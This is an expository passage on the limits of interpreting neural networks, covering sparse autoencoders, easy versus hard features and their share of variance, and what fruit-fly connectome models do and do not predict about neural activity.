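Researchers often learn variables from the activity instead of choosing them by hand. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that a list can be incomplete, and that features in a larger autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. These findings count against many researchers' hope that the features were the model's basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues suggest choosing whatever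 size suits the task. The choice isn't entirely arbitrary, however. Hu and colleagues, who advise researchers to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis, cite work in which separately trained autoencoders differed in their individual features but found much the same subspaces of activity.

### The quieter variable

Even when an analysis looks for the right kind of variable, it may reveal only some of the variables the network uses. Suppose that one unit signals an easy feature with +3 or −3 and another signals a hard feature with +1 or −1. The next layer can recover both features perfectly from the signs of the two units, but the easy feature accounts for 90 per cent of the variance.

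*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two properties of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum could recover and a hard one that required a highly nonlinear calculation. The network reported both correctly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained more than half of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. The largest patterns of activity separated the inputs clearly by the easy property and hardly at all by the hard one. When the researchers compared networks by the similarity of their activity, the network that computed both properties looked very much like one trained only on the easy property.

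The order of learning explains part of the imbalance. Networks tend to learn easy properties first, and training on the hard one first narrowed the gap. Networks can also represent the hard property in several forms that no linear transformation converts into one another, which spreads its variance over more dimensions.

A decoder would do better here than the methods that look for large patterns. The network's own last step is linear, so a linear decoder trained on the hard property would succeed. But the experimenter has to think of the property first. Interventions have the same problem, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, because researchers usually intervene on patterns their analysis has already found. A strong intervention on one pattern can also hide the effects of the others and make that pattern look like the only cause.

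Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on numbers that stay encrypted at every step, with a result that is correct once decrypted. A computation could therefore use a variable at every step even though no simple decoder could find it. Such computation is very slow, which is a reason to expect that brains and ordinary networks don't work this way. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of what the system does, since an account that includes only the easy property would fail to explain half of the small network's answers. Nobody has such a description for a language model or an animal.

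### Flies with a wiring diagram

Researchers now have part of the access to some brains that they have to artificial networks. A connectome is a map of every neuron and synapse in a piece of nervous system, made from electron microscope images. The one for the fruit fly's central brain covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The map gives the number of synapses between two cells, but Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) stress in *Connectomes* that this number is not the strength of the connection. The map also leaves out how each cell responds over time, the electrical connections between cells, and the slower chemical signals that change how circuits behave.

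Researchers have nevertheless predicted a surprising amount from wiring. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates the fly's whole central brain with very simple neurons. The researchers took connection strengths from synapse counts and adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse. Activating the fly's sugar sensors in the simulation drove the motor neuron that lifts part of its proboscis. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron responded in only 1 of 100 simulations.

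They then used light to activate 106 types of cell in real flies. The model had predicted that 11 of them would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 that it predicted would have no effect, 4 had one. The model was right about 101 types, but always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 92. Its 10 successes out of 11 are more impressive, because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect.

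Some of the failures probably come from what the map lacks. One cell type inhibits a second, which inhibits a third that helps to drive the motor neuron. Activating the first should free the third from inhibition, but every neuron in the model is silent at rest, so removing the inhibition has no effect. Another cell type seems to act through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Knocking down a gene that cells need to make these molecules had the same effect on the flies' behavior as silencing that cell type.

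Wiring can also suggest what a cell responds to. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from connections alone that several cell types in the fly's visual system signal the local orientation of a pattern. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction for one group, the Dm3 cells.

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence of what wiring leaves undecided. The researchers built a model of 45,669 visual neurons with 1.5 million connections taken from the wiring map, which left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. They set these by training the model to detect motion in videos, without recordings of neural activity. Across 50 trained versions,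 the typical prediction of whether a cell prefers light or dark was correct for all 32 cell types where experimenters knew the answer. With random values for the 734 numbers, the same wiring still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but predicted preferences for direction of motion poorly.

Training didn't remove all the ambiguity. A cell type called T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. In some trained versions it preferred upward motion, in others downward motion, and in others it had no preference, although the wiring and the task were identical. The upward versions did the task best, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316 for the downward ones. The upward and downward versions also differed in whether two of the cells that feed T4c prefer light or dark.

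A recording could settle this, since keeping only the versions in which T4c prefers upward motion was enough to give both input cells the correct preferences. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that one wiring diagram is compatible with many patterns of activity but recordings from a small subset of neurons can narrow them down.

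Short paths connect almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, but signals may not spread everywhere. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses a linear model of the brain's activity, in which stimulating one small circuit has little effect on neurons outside it. A path on the map shows only that a signal could get from one cell to another, so experimenters will have to stimulate cells in living flies to find out how far signals travel.
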